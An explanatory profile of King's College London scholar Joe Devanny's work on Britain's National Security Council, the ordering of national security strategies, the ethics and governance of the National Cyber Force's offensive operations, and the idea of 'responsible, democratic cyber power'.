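# Joe Devanny on UK national security strategy, cyber power and defence AI

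## Joe Devanny and the machinery of British national security strategy

Joe Devanny is a senior lecturer at King's College London, where he teaches national security studies in the Department of War Studies and is also deputy director of the college's Centre for Defence Studies. He studies how British governments set their security priorities, which committees and officials turn those priorities into policy, and whether departments carry it out. Much of his work concerns cyber operations, and he has written a little on artificial intelligence in defence.

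Devanny has a doctorate in political theory from Cambridge and worked for the UK government from 2007 to 2013, according to his author page at The Conversation. After a short time in academic publishing, he was a postdoctoral researcher from 2014 to 2016 at King's College London and the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how government works. His post was part of a project on how Whitehall, the central departments of British government, changed between 1979 and 2010. The project's first publication was the Institute for Government's *The National Security Council* (2014), which Devanny wrote with Josh Harris. In 2022–23 he was a British Academy fellow at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office), according to his King's profile, *Joseph Devanny*. He also writes on US cyber strategy, Brazil and development policy.

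### Committee, adviser, secretariat, strategy

Britain divides security policy among departments. The Foreign Office runs diplomacy and aid, the Ministry of Defence (MoD) runs the armed forces, the Home Office deals with terrorism and crime, and the intelligence agencies work alongside all of them. A problem such as a Russian cyber attack on a hospital falls to several of these, so someone at the centre of government has to coordinate them.

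Since May 2010 that job has belonged to the National Security Council (NSC), a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister. In *National security planning should be an important part of any party’s preparations*, Devanny and Harris (2014) described its weekly routine under its founder, David Cameron. The permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each department, met first to prepare. The prime minister set the agenda, usually two topics. Senior ministers then discussed them in the same room as the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces. Afterwards a network of officials' committees followed up the ministers' decisions.

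The National Security Adviser (NSA) runs this process for the prime minister. According to the Institute for Government's *National security adviser*, the post, which Cameron created when he set up the NSC, absorbed several older jobs, including those of the prime minister's foreign policy adviser and intelligence co-ordinator. The adviser's staff is the National Security Secretariat, many of whose officials are on loan from departments and agencies. According to its *About us* page, the secretariat's current duties include overseeing delivery of the 2025 National Security Strategy and preparing for crises through COBR, the government's emergency committee.

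Two of the organisations that answer to this system recur throughout Devanny's work. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the signals intelligence agency, collects and analyses communications and also protects British networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that helps government, companies and the public defend themselves. The government set it up in 2016, building on GCHQ's older information-security arm, because ministers had concluded that private companies would not protect themselves well enough without more active help from government. A separate body, the National Cyber Force, created in 2020, carries out offensive cyber operations.

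The National Security Strategy (NSS) is the system's top-level document and states the government's overall priorities. Narrower strategies for defence, cyber security or particular regions follow it and explain how departments will pursue those priorities. Devanny (2025) shows this pattern in cyber policy in *The U.K.’s Cybersecurity Refresh*, an article for the American website Lawfare. Gordon Brown's government published the first NSS in 2008 and the first cyber strategy in 2009. The 2010 NSS preceded the 2011 cyber strategy, the 2015 NSS preceded the 2016 cyber strategy, and the 2021 Integrated Review, which served as the NSS, preceded the National Cyber Strategy 2022. By convention, a new NSS appears every five years, matching the maximum interval between general elections. Governments have kept to that timetable only in 2010 and 2015, and have otherwise revised their strategy midway,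 as Rishi Sunak did when he refreshed the Integrated Review in 2023.

### What the 2014 report found

Devanny and Harris concluded that the NSC worked, mainly because Cameron attended regularly. The committee was not very original. It resembled the Committee of Imperial Defence, which dated from 1902 and also brought ministers together with military officers and officials. The NSC differed from its more recent predecessors because the prime minister kept using it, week after week, for several years.

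The prime minister's involvement matters because each department has its own minister, budget and view of the national interest, and little incentive to give way to a committee. Departments find a committee harder to ignore when the prime minister chairs it and will ask next week what happened. Devanny and Harris call this a "forcing" mechanism, and describe the "halo" that a prime minister's attention gives a committee. The officials' committees below use gentler means to keep departments cooperating. The arrangement is therefore fragile. Devanny (2015), in *Co-ordinating UK Foreign and Security Policy*, again tied the council's success to the prime minister's investment in it, and he has repeated the point about every prime minister since.

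Insiders were enthusiastic about the council. Sir Iain Lobban, a former head of GCHQ, praised it for turning "the sentiment in the room" into "tasking for each organisation". Civil Service Quarterly's *10 years of the National Security Council* (2020) quotes a former senior intelligence official who compared its creation to "the lights coming on", since under the old arrangements it had been hard to tell what ministers had decided, if anything. The government's reply to MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Decision-making in Defence Policy* (2015) also welcomed the committee's view that the council had made accountability clearer. Most of this praise comes from people who had gained regular access to ministers or who ran the system. It is good evidence that the agencies received clearer instructions, but much weaker evidence that the decisions improved. The Institute for Government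 concedes in its summary of the report that the government did not appear to foresee the Arab Spring, the crisis in Ukraine or the rise of Islamic State.

The sharpest criticism came from Lord Richards, a former Chief of the Defence Staff. According to the government's *National Security Council* page, the council is meant to make ministers consider security "in the round and in a strategic way". Richards, who had sat in the meetings, thought they failed to do this. In his view, ministers believed they were being strategic because the subject was Russia or Libya, when "we were talking about policy goals". Devanny and Harris did not really dispute this. They answered that Cameron had built the council to take operational decisions and follow them through, and that a prime minister who wanted longer-range discussion could put it on the agenda. The committee's rules do allow this, but that helps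 little if prime ministers seldom want such discussion. Baroness Neville-Jones, who had overseen much of the planning for the council while in opposition, told MPs that Cameron's own way of thinking was "highly operational", according to the Institute for Government's *National security inputs*.

Cameron's first two national security advisers were both career diplomats, and Devanny and Harris thought that other departments would stop seeing the NSA as an honest broker if the post came to belong to the Foreign Office. They also doubted whether the secretariat, although large by Cabinet Office standards, could hold its own against the MoD in the next defence review. By July 2016, when *Could Theresa May's appointment prompt a rethink* (Devanny, 2016) assessed the system that May was inheriting, governments had cut both the secretariat's total staff and its senior leadership.

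### The reforms he proposes

Devanny has never proposed a fixed structure for the centre of government. In *The next UK government should reform the national security process*, written during the 2024 election campaign, he said there is "no single, permanently good way" to arrange it, because so much depends on how a prime minister likes to work. An adviser may be a quiet organiser, a public spokesman or an envoy to foreign capitals, as long as everyone knows which role the adviser has.

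Within that latitude, Devanny argues that the NSC should stay small, at about eight to ten regular attendees, and meet often with the prime minister present, since departments will take repeated absence as a sign that they can ignore it. He thinks it should both think about strategy and press departments to deliver, and he considers the choice between the two a false one. He also thinks Sunak should have waited until after the election to name General Gwyn Jenkins as NSA, because an incoming prime minister might reasonably want somebody else.

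His most concrete proposal is that the secretariat should hire more people from universities, think tanks, charities and business. He suggests 20% of new recruits over five years as an achievable aim. Because the figure applies only to new recruits, the outside share of the whole staff would rise more slowly. Devanny argues that a closed group of career officials will tend to share assumptions. He sees value in existing remedies, such as a "shadow NSC" in which junior officials discuss the same topics as the ministers, but thinks their effect is limited. In 2016 he had suggested to May a group of politically appointed advisers who could challenge official advice, or a standing panel of outside experts like the one Brown had convened. The *National security inputs* article identifies slow security checks and academic careers that do not reward a spell in government as the practical obstacles.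 Devanny gives no case in which outsiders changed a British decision for the better, so the proposal rests on a general argument for diversity of view.

Devanny is more definite that the centre should keep a full-time national security adviser. In 2018 Sir Mark Sedwill became cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while remaining national security adviser. *Mark Sedwill's three hats* (Devanny, 2019) set out the case for this arrangement fairly: earlier cabinet secretaries had also advised on security, Sedwill knew the field far better than most of them, and he could appoint more deputies to share the load. But he still had the same two security deputies, and the prime minister now had only part of his time. Devanny could not see why a full-time adviser would have been worth having in 2017 but not in 2019. Jill Rutter, writing for the Institute for Government, disagreed,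 arguing that any new adviser would have had Sedwill "breathing down their neck". The arrangement ended when Sedwill left in 2020.

### How strong should the centre be?

Sir Mark Lyall Grant, the national security adviser in 2016, defended a small secretariat as "mainly a co-ordinating" body. On this view, departments have the knowledge and the staff, and the centre should arrange their work without duplicating it. Devanny accepts that this can succeed if the prime minister is content to rely on cabinet ministers for ideas and delivery, but a prime minister who wants to shape policy personally will need more people at the centre. Departments may resist, particularly if the centre grows by taking their experts, as *National security inputs* warned. *The Strategic Defence and Security Review Britain Needs*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, goes well beyond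 Devanny in calling for an adviser with the staff and authority to draw up plans and enforce them across government.

A more serious objection is that moving power from departments to the centre puts it where Parliament sees less of it. Ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, whereas the NSA answers to the prime minister. Keir Starmer's government dropped Jenkins's appointment and in November 2024 announced Jonathan Powell, once Tony Blair's chief of staff, who became the first NSA to hold the post as a special adviser, a political appointee. The government then refused to let Powell give evidence to the joint parliamentary committee on the NSS, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *Effective parliamentary scrutiny of foreign defence and security policy* (2025). The same publication includes a warning from Lord Beamish, of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee,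 that without more resources his committee might not "keep its doors open". Devanny's 2024 article, which is about serving the prime minister better, does not address this objection.

Powell's status as a special adviser also complicated the chain of command. Special advisers cannot manage civil servants or control budgets, so the heads of the intelligence agencies and Powell's own deputies had to report to the cabinet secretary. Alex Thomas, in *Jonathan Powell’s appointment as national security adviser*, noted that Cameron had created the post to bring coherence to a scattered set of jobs, and asked how the new arrangement would preserve that coherence. Matthew Savill, in RUSI's *Starmer’s New National Security Adviser* (2024), thought that closeness to the prime minister could strengthen the role, but expected a political adviser to be more likely to leave when political fortunes changed.

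Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and removed many of his predecessor's allies, according to The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026). Powell stayed, and Burnham was still backing him in late October, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Burnham backs national security adviser amid row over wife’s Palestine Action post* (2026) reported. A change of governing party would be a harder test of Savill's prediction than this one handover within the same party. The centre of government is also changing again. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) refers to a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet.

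### Why the order of strategies matters

Devanny saw Labour's first year in office as a case of strategies written in the wrong order. When Starmer became prime minister in July 2024, the most recent top-level statement was Sunak's 2023 refresh of the Integrated Review. Starmer at first decided that he didn't need a new NSS, and his government immediately began a Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which covered only defence. In February 2025 he changed his mind and commissioned a quick NSS, aiming to have both documents ready for the NATO summit that June. The SDR came out on 2 June, and the NSS, which should have guided it, came out on 24 June.

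Devanny's objection follows from what each document is for. In an NSS, the government weighs defence against diplomacy, aid, intelligence and domestic resilience, and decides which threats matter most. A defence review is for working out what forces those judgements require. A government that begins with the defence review must either borrow its predecessor's priorities or let the reviewers assume some of their own. By the time ministers consider the whole strategy, they have largely settled one expensive part of it. Savill saw the same risk in 2024, when he urged the NSA to watch how a defence-only review might affect other security capabilities.

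In *Strong and stable*, a 2019 essay for the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to Labour, Devanny objected to a Conservative plan to fix departmental budgets before reviewing national security: "Strategy must come first; resources should follow." He raised a similar concern about the Labour government's decision to pay for higher defence spending by cutting the aid budget by 40 percent. He could not tell whether anyone had first assessed how the cut would affect national security or whether ministers had simply needed the money.

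How long the SDR and NSS took weakens the case for Starmer's first decision. Before the election, Cornish and Roberts warned in *UK defence review 2025* that another full review of defence and security would leave the system "in a vacuum for nigh on two years", with officials putting off decisions until it reported. A narrower review promised to be faster, but the SDR still took eleven months, and the NSS took about four once Starmer had asked for it. Writing the NSS first might have delayed the SDR only modestly, although the NSS could also draw on work the defence reviewers had already done.

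Devanny's argument about the order is based on sound procedure. He does not show that the order changed the result, and in his Lawfare article he names no decision in the SDR that an earlier NSS would have altered. He also does not think every problem calls for a new document. In cyber security, he wrote, Labour could have built a robust programme through to 2029 by carrying out existing commitments and passing long-delayed legislation. In May 2025, ministers nevertheless announced another cyber strategy.

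## How Britain should use offensive cyber operations

An offensive cyber operation uses a computer network to disrupt, damage or destroy something belonging to an adversary. The target might be a terrorist group's propaganda site, an air defence system, or the servers of a ransomware gang, which locks up its victims' data and demands payment. Spies often break into networks in the same way, but they copy data and try to leave everything working. Devanny set out his main views on these operations between December 2020 and May 2021, soon after Boris Johnson had announced the National Cyber Force. As in his work on the NSC, he worried that ministers might have paid for a new instrument without deciding what it was for.

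### The National Cyber Force

The National Cyber Force (NCF) belongs jointly to the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and the intelligence agencies. GCHQ contributes its knowledge of foreign networks, the MoD provides military planners and scientists, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) brings its skill in running agents. According to *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the NCF's first public account of how it operates, the MoD and the agencies will each supply about half the staff once the force reaches full size.

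The foreign secretary and the defence secretary are jointly accountable for the NCF. The NSC sets its priorities, officials across government translate these into requirements, and ministers approve its activities. The force works under the laws that govern intelligence agencies' interference with computers, chiefly the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, so ministers must find an operation necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews how the force uses these powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees it. In RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’*, the intelligence specialist Dan Lomas observed that the committee had been quiet about the force, and asked what would happen when the two secretaries disagreed.

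*The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) traces how GCHQ and the MoD came to share control of offensive cyber operations after arguing over it for years. In 2013 Britain became the first country to admit to having offensive cyber capabilities. The two organisations reportedly began a joint programme in 2014, and by 2017 the defence secretary said that Britain routinely used offensive cyber against Islamic State. In September 2018, six months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the government pledged £250 million for a larger force, which would grow from 500 people to 2,000. By November 2020, when Boris Johnson announced that the National Cyber Force was operating, the target had risen to 3,000 by 2030.

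Even with 3,000 people, the NCF would be half the size that US Cyber Command, its American military counterpart, was in 2021. Devanny and his co-authors also thought headcount alone was little guide to what the force could do. A force that hires quickly and accepts less skilled recruits will have different capabilities from one that waits for expert operators.

### Turning off the lights in Moscow

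Devanny (2020) opened *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber* with a possible operation to turn off the lights in Moscow, which senior defence sources had described to journalists. The Sunday Times reported the idea in October 2018, according to the notes to the essay's original version, the Foreign Policy Centre's *The ethics of offensive cyber operations*. Devanny asked when an elected government could justify such an operation and how ministers should decide. The law gave only part of the answer, because it was unclear when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force. It might have to injure people or break equipment, or serious economic damage might be enough.

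Devanny drew on the sociologist Max Weber for a moral standard. Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction, under which people follow their principles whatever happens, from an ethic of responsibility, under which they answer for the consequences of what they do. Devanny argued that voters expect political leaders to answer for consequences, including the effects on things that benefit everyone, such as a secure internet and a sound financial system.

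He then sorted operations by their purpose, simplifying a five-step scale proposed by Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC. "Skirmishing" covers action against the networks that hostile states, terrorists and criminals use to do harm, and Devanny thought governments could justify it fairly easily. Strategic "cyber solo" operations threaten or attack an adversary's infrastructure outside a war, to deter or punish. Wartime operations support the armed forces, and ministers can judge them by the established rules on military necessity, proportionality, sparing civilians and avoiding unnecessary suffering.

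Outside a war, blacking out Moscow would be a cyber solo operation. British operators would have to get into the systems that control the city's electricity and hide code there, probably long before anyone ordered them to use it. Using it would cut power to households, hospitals and transport, as well as to any ministry or barracks on the same supply. Most of the people harmed would have had no part in whatever Russia had done to prompt the attack.

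Devanny did not think the decision would be easy even if ministers merely let the Kremlin know that they could cut the power, hoping to gain the benefit without the harm. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, so ministers would have to be willing to carry it out. Russian engineers who found the code might also mistake it for the start of an attack, which could set off the crisis the threat was meant to prevent.

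He also applied a test from Kant, asking what would happen if every capable state did the same. Power grids and hospitals around the world would be in more danger, including Britain's. Britain would also undermine rules it asks others to respect. As Lawfare notes, the norms of state behaviour the UN endorsed in 2021 include one against cyber activities that damage critical infrastructure.

Adversaries can also find a cyber weapon on their own networks, copy it and use it. Hackers obtained and published tools belonging to the US National Security Agency, and criminals and hostile states then used them. The best-known result was WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware, which spread worldwide and disrupted the National Health Service. If an agency keeps a software flaw secret so that it can attack Russia, British hospitals that use the same software remain vulnerable.

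In a war, planners would have to assess a cyber attack that caused a blackout as they would an air raid on a power station, weighing the military gain against the harm to civilians. Cutting power to a whole city would be much harder to justify than cutting it to one headquarters.

Devanny did not rule out the Moscow operation. He conceded that, unless adversaries changed their behaviour, such deterrent operations might become an important part of the NCF's work. But he concluded that Britain had few expert operators and would do better to use them for skirmishing and for supporting the armed forces. He did not estimate how much deterrence Britain would lose by leaving civilian infrastructure alone, but later assessments suggest that the loss would be small. Tim Stevens, a colleague at King's, wrote in the 2023 RUSI commentary that threats of cyber punishment rarely work. The NCF accepts that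 there is little evidence for cyber operations as a main source of deterrence.

The ethical problem is less obvious when an operation is precise. Lord Sedwill, the former cabinet secretary, said that Britain took "discreet measures" against Russian leaders after the Salisbury poisoning, including cyber operations. Devanny imagined a cyber operation against those leaders' illicit wealth. It would kill nobody and might affect only one bank account, so ministers could easily approve it without considering what would happen to the financial system if states began tampering with banks.

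Most of his recommendations would therefore put such questions to ministers. He wanted the prime minister to chair the meetings that made these decisions where time allowed, with the attorney general, foreign secretary and defence secretary present. He also wanted the NSC to revive its ministerial sub-committee on cyber and put it in charge of the "equities process", in which officials decide whether to report a newly found software flaw to its maker or keep it for spying and attack. At the time, only the hardest cases reached a secretary of state. He argued that the Intelligence and Security Committee needed more money and more staff from outside the agencies. It was still short of resources more than four years later, as its chair's warning about closure showed.

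Devanny's general rule was that Britain should keep a "minimum effective offensive cyber capability". Britain would retain only the security flaws and tools needed for a carefully chosen set of operations, and design those tools so that they could not spread out of control.

### Choosing among the NCF's missions

Johnson had said the NCF would act against terrorists, serious criminals and hostile states, and support the armed forces. In the King's report of April 2021, Devanny and colleagues thought it could not do all of this equally well. They recommended that most of its operations be persistent, low-level action against the networks of hostile states and criminal groups, and that the rest support military operations. They argued that this was demanding enough, and less controversial than preparing to attack critical infrastructure. They also warned ministers against treating the force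 as a technical fix, because it could disrupt particular groups but would not win a war by itself. They thought improving Britain's own cyber security should come first.

They did not regard cyber operations as inherently worse than other kinds of force. If a cyber operation can achieve a military aim with less harm than a bomb, commanders may even have a duty to choose it. They complained that British governments had explained when the law allowed such operations but said much less about when they should use them.

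Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, sees the balance of missions differently. In RUSI's *Perspectives on the Next UK National Cyber Strategy* (2025), he wrote that offensive cyber has only "some narrow relevance to cyber security" and is useful against many other threats. If he is right, a force that spends most of its time on hostile hackers is neglecting much of what it could do. The report partly addresses this by supporting military operations, but it gives no figures on which missions have worked best. Such figures would be hard to compile because the government publishes almost nothing about individual operations.

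The report is more convincing on who should make these choices. The MoD was to be the largest contributor to the NCF, while GCHQ had more experience and supplied its first commander. The report argues that neither should get to set the force's direction by virtue of its money or expertise. The NSC's cyber sub-committee appeared not to have met since Johnson took office in July 2019, although the government had since announced a smaller ministerial group. The report calls for a senior minister to lead that group and for a deputy national security adviser who would work only on cyber, like the one the White House had just appointed. It also recommends that the Cabinet Office audit the cyber workforce across defence and intelligence, because GCHQ or the NCSC might need the same specialists as the NCF.

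The location of the new headquarters was part of this problem. The government had promised to put it in the north of England, while GCHQ and the MoD's cyber staff worked in the south and west. The authors feared that specialists would refuse to move, or that the building would become a "Potemkin office" for visiting ministers. They advised the government to budget for relocation and to consider a training school on the site. The government later chose Samlesbury in Lancashire.

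Five years later the question of priorities was still open. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection that the NCF funded, Prince still asks what the force's fundamental role is. He doubts that it can be the government's only offensive cyber organisation, and suggests that it become a centre of expertise supporting others. In the same volume Carolyn Swinney, an RAF officer, writes that the military's new CyberEM Command now sets the NCF's operational priorities. If those include priorities for its work against criminals and terrorists, defence has gained the kind of control that Devanny and his co-authors wanted ministers to hold.

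### Counterforce and countervalue

In *What Will Britain's New Cyber Force Actually Do?*, published on the American defence website War on the Rocks, Devanny and Stevens (2021) asked how a body with borrowed staff and priorities set elsewhere would decide what to do, and what Britain should promise not to do. They called the NCF a British "fudge", or unsatisfying compromise. It brought skills and legal powers together under one commander, but its parent organisations might share only what they could spare. Devanny and Stevens repeated the call for a deputy adviser on cyber, who would also oversee the equities process. Until then, that process had involved spies and defenders arguing over whether to keep flaws secret. A growing offensive force would have its own reasons for secrecy.

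They borrowed two terms from nuclear strategy to classify targets. A counterforce strike hits an enemy's weapons and forces, and a countervalue strike hits what its society depends on, such as its cities. In cyber operations, counterforce targets include military systems and the servers that hostile hackers work from. Countervalue targets include civilian energy and transport networks, so the Moscow blackout is a countervalue operation.

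Devanny and Stevens wanted Britain to put counterforce first and to say so in international talks. Russian attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure had caused widespread outrage, and the government had begun to call Britain a "responsible, democratic cyber power". A commitment on targets would give that phrase some definite meaning. They also wanted Britain to develop as few capabilities as possible against critical civilian infrastructure, and to press for hospitals to be off limits to states and the criminals they shelter.

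They allowed one exception, for attacks on infrastructure that might be necessary as a last resort when deterrence had failed. This weakens the proposal more than they acknowledge. An attack on a power grid needs access and preparation, so a government that wants the option in a crisis must start work in peacetime. It would then run several of the risks Devanny described in his 2020 essay, including the discovery of its code and the temptation to keep flaws secret. The commitment would still rule out routine attacks on civilian services, but other states would have to trust Britain's account of what it had prepared and why.

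Other writers object that restraint of any kind puts Britain at a disadvantage. Abaigeal Lorge, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, called the effort Britain puts into behaving responsibly a "handicap". In the 2026 collection that MacColl and colleagues edited, Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos argue that this effort may limit Britain's ability to fight effective cyber campaigns in wartime. The campaigns they describe include degrading civilian infrastructure, which Devanny and Stevens would keep as a last resort. In another chapter, Charl van der Walt and colleagues reply that Russia and China also work under constraints, and that precision and accountability can make British operations more effective.

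### What the NCF disclosed in 2023

In a paper of April 2023, the NCF said that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated, meaning that staff assess the likely effects in advance, including the risk of escalation. The paper covered many of the points on which Devanny and his co-authors had asked for clarity, though it did not respond to him by name.

| What Devanny and his co-authors wanted | What the NCF's paper provided |
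|---|---|
| A public account of the rules for operations | Largely met: it named the laws, ministers and oversight bodies, and described ethical checks in planning |
| Cyber security ahead of offence | Met in principle: it put resilience at the heart of Britain's defence |
| Tools that do not spread out of control | Met in principle: it promised predictable, controllable capabilities |
| Regular assessment of results | Partly met: it admitted that effects are hard to measure and said new methods were in development |
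| A ranking of missions | Left open: it said that the force must prioritise, but gave no order |
| A commitment to counterforce targeting | Left open: it criticised Russia and Iran for disabling infrastructure, but made no pledge of its own |
| Closer ministerial control of the equities process | Left open: it did not mention the process |

Devanny and Stevens had also complained that nobody spoke publicly for the force, whose commander was then anonymous. By the launch of the paper, he had been publicly named as James Babbage and was giving quotes to the press.

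The promise to obey international law is less restrictive than it sounds. Pia Hüsch, a legal researcher at RUSI, pointed out in the institute's commentary on the paper that Britain takes a controversial view of sovereignty in cyberspace. On that view, some operations inside other countries' networks are lawful even though many governments would consider them illegal. A pledge on targets would therefore add limits that a general promise to follow the law does not.

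The NCF gives an operational reason for saying little about what it does. An adversary can often replace a disabled system quickly, so the NCF may prefer to make the system unreliable over a long period, until its users stop trusting their data or equipment. It calls this approach the "doctrine of cognitive effect". The confusion lasts longer if the users do not realise they are under attack. The NCF generally does not acknowledge its operations, because doing so would end the users' uncertainty and help them improve their defences.

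Devanny accepts much of this. In 2020 he called operational secrecy "manifestly necessary" and did not insist that the government disclose even how ministers reached their decisions. But in the 2023 RUSI commentary he replied that if the government says too little, it may fail to get its message across. He thought the paper set a good example for other states. He suggested that the NCF could next explain how it applied its principles and publicise some successes, as the National Crime Agency had done after operations against cybercrime websites. The comparison is imperfect, because police who seize a criminal website usually want its users to know, whereas an NCF operation may depend on the target never finding out.

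In his foreword to the King's report, Ciaran Martin more usefully distinguished operations, some of which have to stay secret, from policies, oversight and strategic posture, which the government can still debate openly. Britain could promise not to attack hospitals without revealing to Russia which networks the NCF had entered. The promise might make Russia less cautious if its leaders now hold back because they are unsure what Britain would attack. But Britain cannot count on operations it hides to create much caution. Erica Lonergan, another contributor to the RUSI commentary, noted that the NCF had not explained how it could keep its operations deniable and still send adversaries a clear signal.

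## From cyber security to cyber power: his assessments of UK cyber strategy

The Integrated Review of 2021 introduced the phrase "responsible, democratic cyber power". It replaced a plainer term, "cyber security", under which governments had written three strategies since 2009. Devanny and Stevens wanted the new phrase to commit Britain to something definite. Devanny assessed the change in an October 2021 essay, a 2023 conference paper and a December 2025 Lawfare article. He had doubts about the wording from the start, but by 2025 he was more worried that governments were not carrying out their existing strategies.

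### What each strategy added

*From Cyber Security to Cyber Power* (Devanny and Dwyer, 2023) follows British cyber strategy under six prime ministers. Brown's 2009 strategy came six years after the American equivalent. The 32-page document aimed to reduce the risks of using cyberspace, exploit the opportunities and improve the government's knowledge and decision-making. It mentioned offensive operations only in a vague line about the need to "intervene against adversaries". In the Lawfare article, Devanny calls this reticence the "Ronan Keating doctrine", after the singer of *When You Say Nothing at All*. Few people in government outside the intelligence agencies took much interest in the subject. A much longer official report on the digital economy, published the same year, did not mention cyber security.

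Cameron's coalition ranked cyber among the four most serious risks to national security and committed £650 million to cyber security over four years, later raised to £860 million, while cutting most other public spending. Almost two-thirds of the original sum went to the intelligence agencies, chiefly GCHQ. The 2011 strategy also gave diplomacy a larger role, and that year the Foreign Office appointed its first senior cyber diplomat and held an international conference in London. But the coalition also cut council budgets, which Devanny thinks probably left much of the public sector less prepared for the cybercrime of the following decade.

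The 2016 strategy came with £1.9 billion in funding, and the government took a more interventionist approach. The new NCSC, led by Ciaran Martin, became the public face of British cyber security. Ministers summarised their priorities as "defend, deter and develop" and declared that the principles of deterrence applied in cyberspace as they did elsewhere.

Johnson's government issued the fourth strategy, the National Cyber Strategy 2022, in December 2021. It had five aims: a stronger cyber industry and workforce, better resilience, a lead in the technologies that matter most, more influence abroad, and action to detect, disrupt and deter adversaries. The government dropped "security" from the title and defined the strategy's subject as cyber power, "the ability to protect and promote national interests in and through cyberspace".

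Sir Jeremy Fleming, then head of GCHQ, had been promoting the term "cyber power" since a speech in Singapore in 2019. It suited a government that had just announced the National Cyber Force, because "cyber security" poorly described attacks on other people's networks. Ministers were also more worried about China and Russia, and about who would control the next generation of technology. Beecroft (2021), in *The UK's Cyber Strategy Is No Longer Just About Security*, read the new strategy as preparation for a contest between democracies and autocracies, including some separation from Chinese technology. National pride also played a part. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's New Vision of Cyber Power* noted that the Integrated Review relied heavily on a Harvard index that ranked Britain third in the world, behind the United States and China.

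Devanny and Dwyer consider the change of title deliberate and aimed largely at audiences abroad. They found the main priorities "remarkably consistent" with those of 2016, although ministers had become much more open about offensive operations and were trying to bring more of government, industry and diplomacy under one heading.

### Where democracies resemble their rivals

The Integrated Review defined cyber power but not the words "responsible" and "democratic" that it placed before the term. In *The Review and Responsible, Democratic Cyber Power*, Devanny (2021) tried to define them by their opposites, starting from the conduct that Britain condemns in Russia, China and North Korea. By this test, a responsible, democratic state does not shelter ransomware gangs, commit cybercrime, or damage another country's civilian infrastructure to coerce or punish that country's government. Devanny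 thought the test fairly reliable, but it was unclear whether espionage and some offensive operations would pass it.

His example of the first was SolarWinds. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers linked to Russia had entered American government networks by hiding code in an update to widely used software. Americans then argued about how severely to punish Russia. Devanny thought they had forgotten Edward Snowden, whose leaks in 2013 had exposed the scale of American and allied digital spying. If Britain condemns an operation like SolarWinds only because it was espionage, it also condemns what its own agencies do. Britain would need a narrower complaint, for instance that the hackers had put thousands of uninvolved companies at risk.

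In May 2021 Devanny and Stevens accepted that Britain might need offensive cyber capabilities to attack infrastructure as a last resort. By October Devanny was listing such capabilities among the grey areas in which a democracy is hard to tell from its rivals. They differ there mostly in who authorises an operation and who reviews it afterwards, and a country whose power station has been hacked cannot see either.

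He also saw a conflict between cyber security and cyber power. The Integrated Review proposed a "whole-of-cyber" approach that would plan defence, espionage and attack together. Devanny thought this sensible, but agreed with Martin that the three would not automatically help one another, so somebody had to rank them. He put security and resilience first. He also thought the government had missed a chance to settle which ministers and officials were in charge of cyber, both in the Integrated Review and in the national security adviser's internal review that followed.

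Conrad Prince was more sceptical of cyber power than Devanny, who was willing to work with the term provided that resilience did not suffer. In RUSI's *What the Integrated Review Means for the UK's Cyber Strategy* (2021), Prince accepted that the NCF and the NCSC should not run duplicate training schemes, but called the case for building policy around cyber power "unproven". He quoted the political scientist Thomas Rid, who had called the notion too "shaky and slippery" to be useful.

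### The 2023 test of "responsible, democratic cyber power"

Devanny and Dwyer presented their paper at CyCon, the annual conference that NATO's cyber defence centre holds in Tallinn. They compared the four published strategies with each other, with the wider security strategies of the time and with speeches by senior officials. They then asked whether "responsible, democratic cyber power" was a coherent and useful idea. This method is better for showing what governments wanted people to believe than what departments did because, as they acknowledge, a published strategy is partly meant to persuade and is often a compromise between institutions.

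On coherence, they found that the meaning had moved. The Integrated Review used "responsible, democratic cyber power" and "responsible cyber power" interchangeably and applied them mainly to the conduct of operations. Nine months later the National Cyber Strategy had stretched the idea to cover human rights, technical standards and opposition to "digital authoritarianism", as the Foreign Office took a larger role. Devanny and Dwyer reconstructed four elements from all this:

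- using the country's cyber industry, skills and agencies together in the national interest
- diplomacy to shape the future of cyberspace, including help for other states with their cyber security
- restrained and proportionate operations that respect international law
- democratic oversight, with some transparency about what the government does

An authoritarian state could pursue the first as readily as Britain. The adjectives depend mostly on the last two.

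Devanny and Dwyer saw some use for the phrase at home. They thought the public might be more forgiving after another leak like Snowden's if GCHQ and the NCF explained themselves in quiet times, and compared this to an insurance policy. Fleming guest-edited the BBC's *Today* programme as part of the same effort. Within government, they thought the broader idea of cyber power did more than the longer phrase to unite departments.

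They identified three difficulties with using the phrase abroad. First, states disagree about what responsibility and democracy mean in international security, so it was hard to measure whether a country qualified. Second, diplomats at the UN already had a shorter and more widely accepted phrase, "responsible state behaviour in cyberspace", which does not tell governments how to run their own countries. The paper cites Johanna Weaver's observation that most states care more about international stability than about liberal values. Third, the word "power" might put off countries that feel they have little of it. Some might read the British phrase as a claim that states have a duty to use cyber operations to protect other populations, although Britain had never said so.

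Devanny and Dwyer concluded that the phrase worked best as a framework for diplomacy and was poorly suited to organising domestic policy. They doubted that "democratic" would last, preferred the emphasis on responsibility, and suggested that Britain might do better to present itself as a helpful partner than as a power. They cared much less about whether the phrase survived than about the quality of the diplomacy, policy and operations behind it. Their verdict is harsher than it sounds, because all three difficulties arise in diplomacy, where they thought the phrase worked best.

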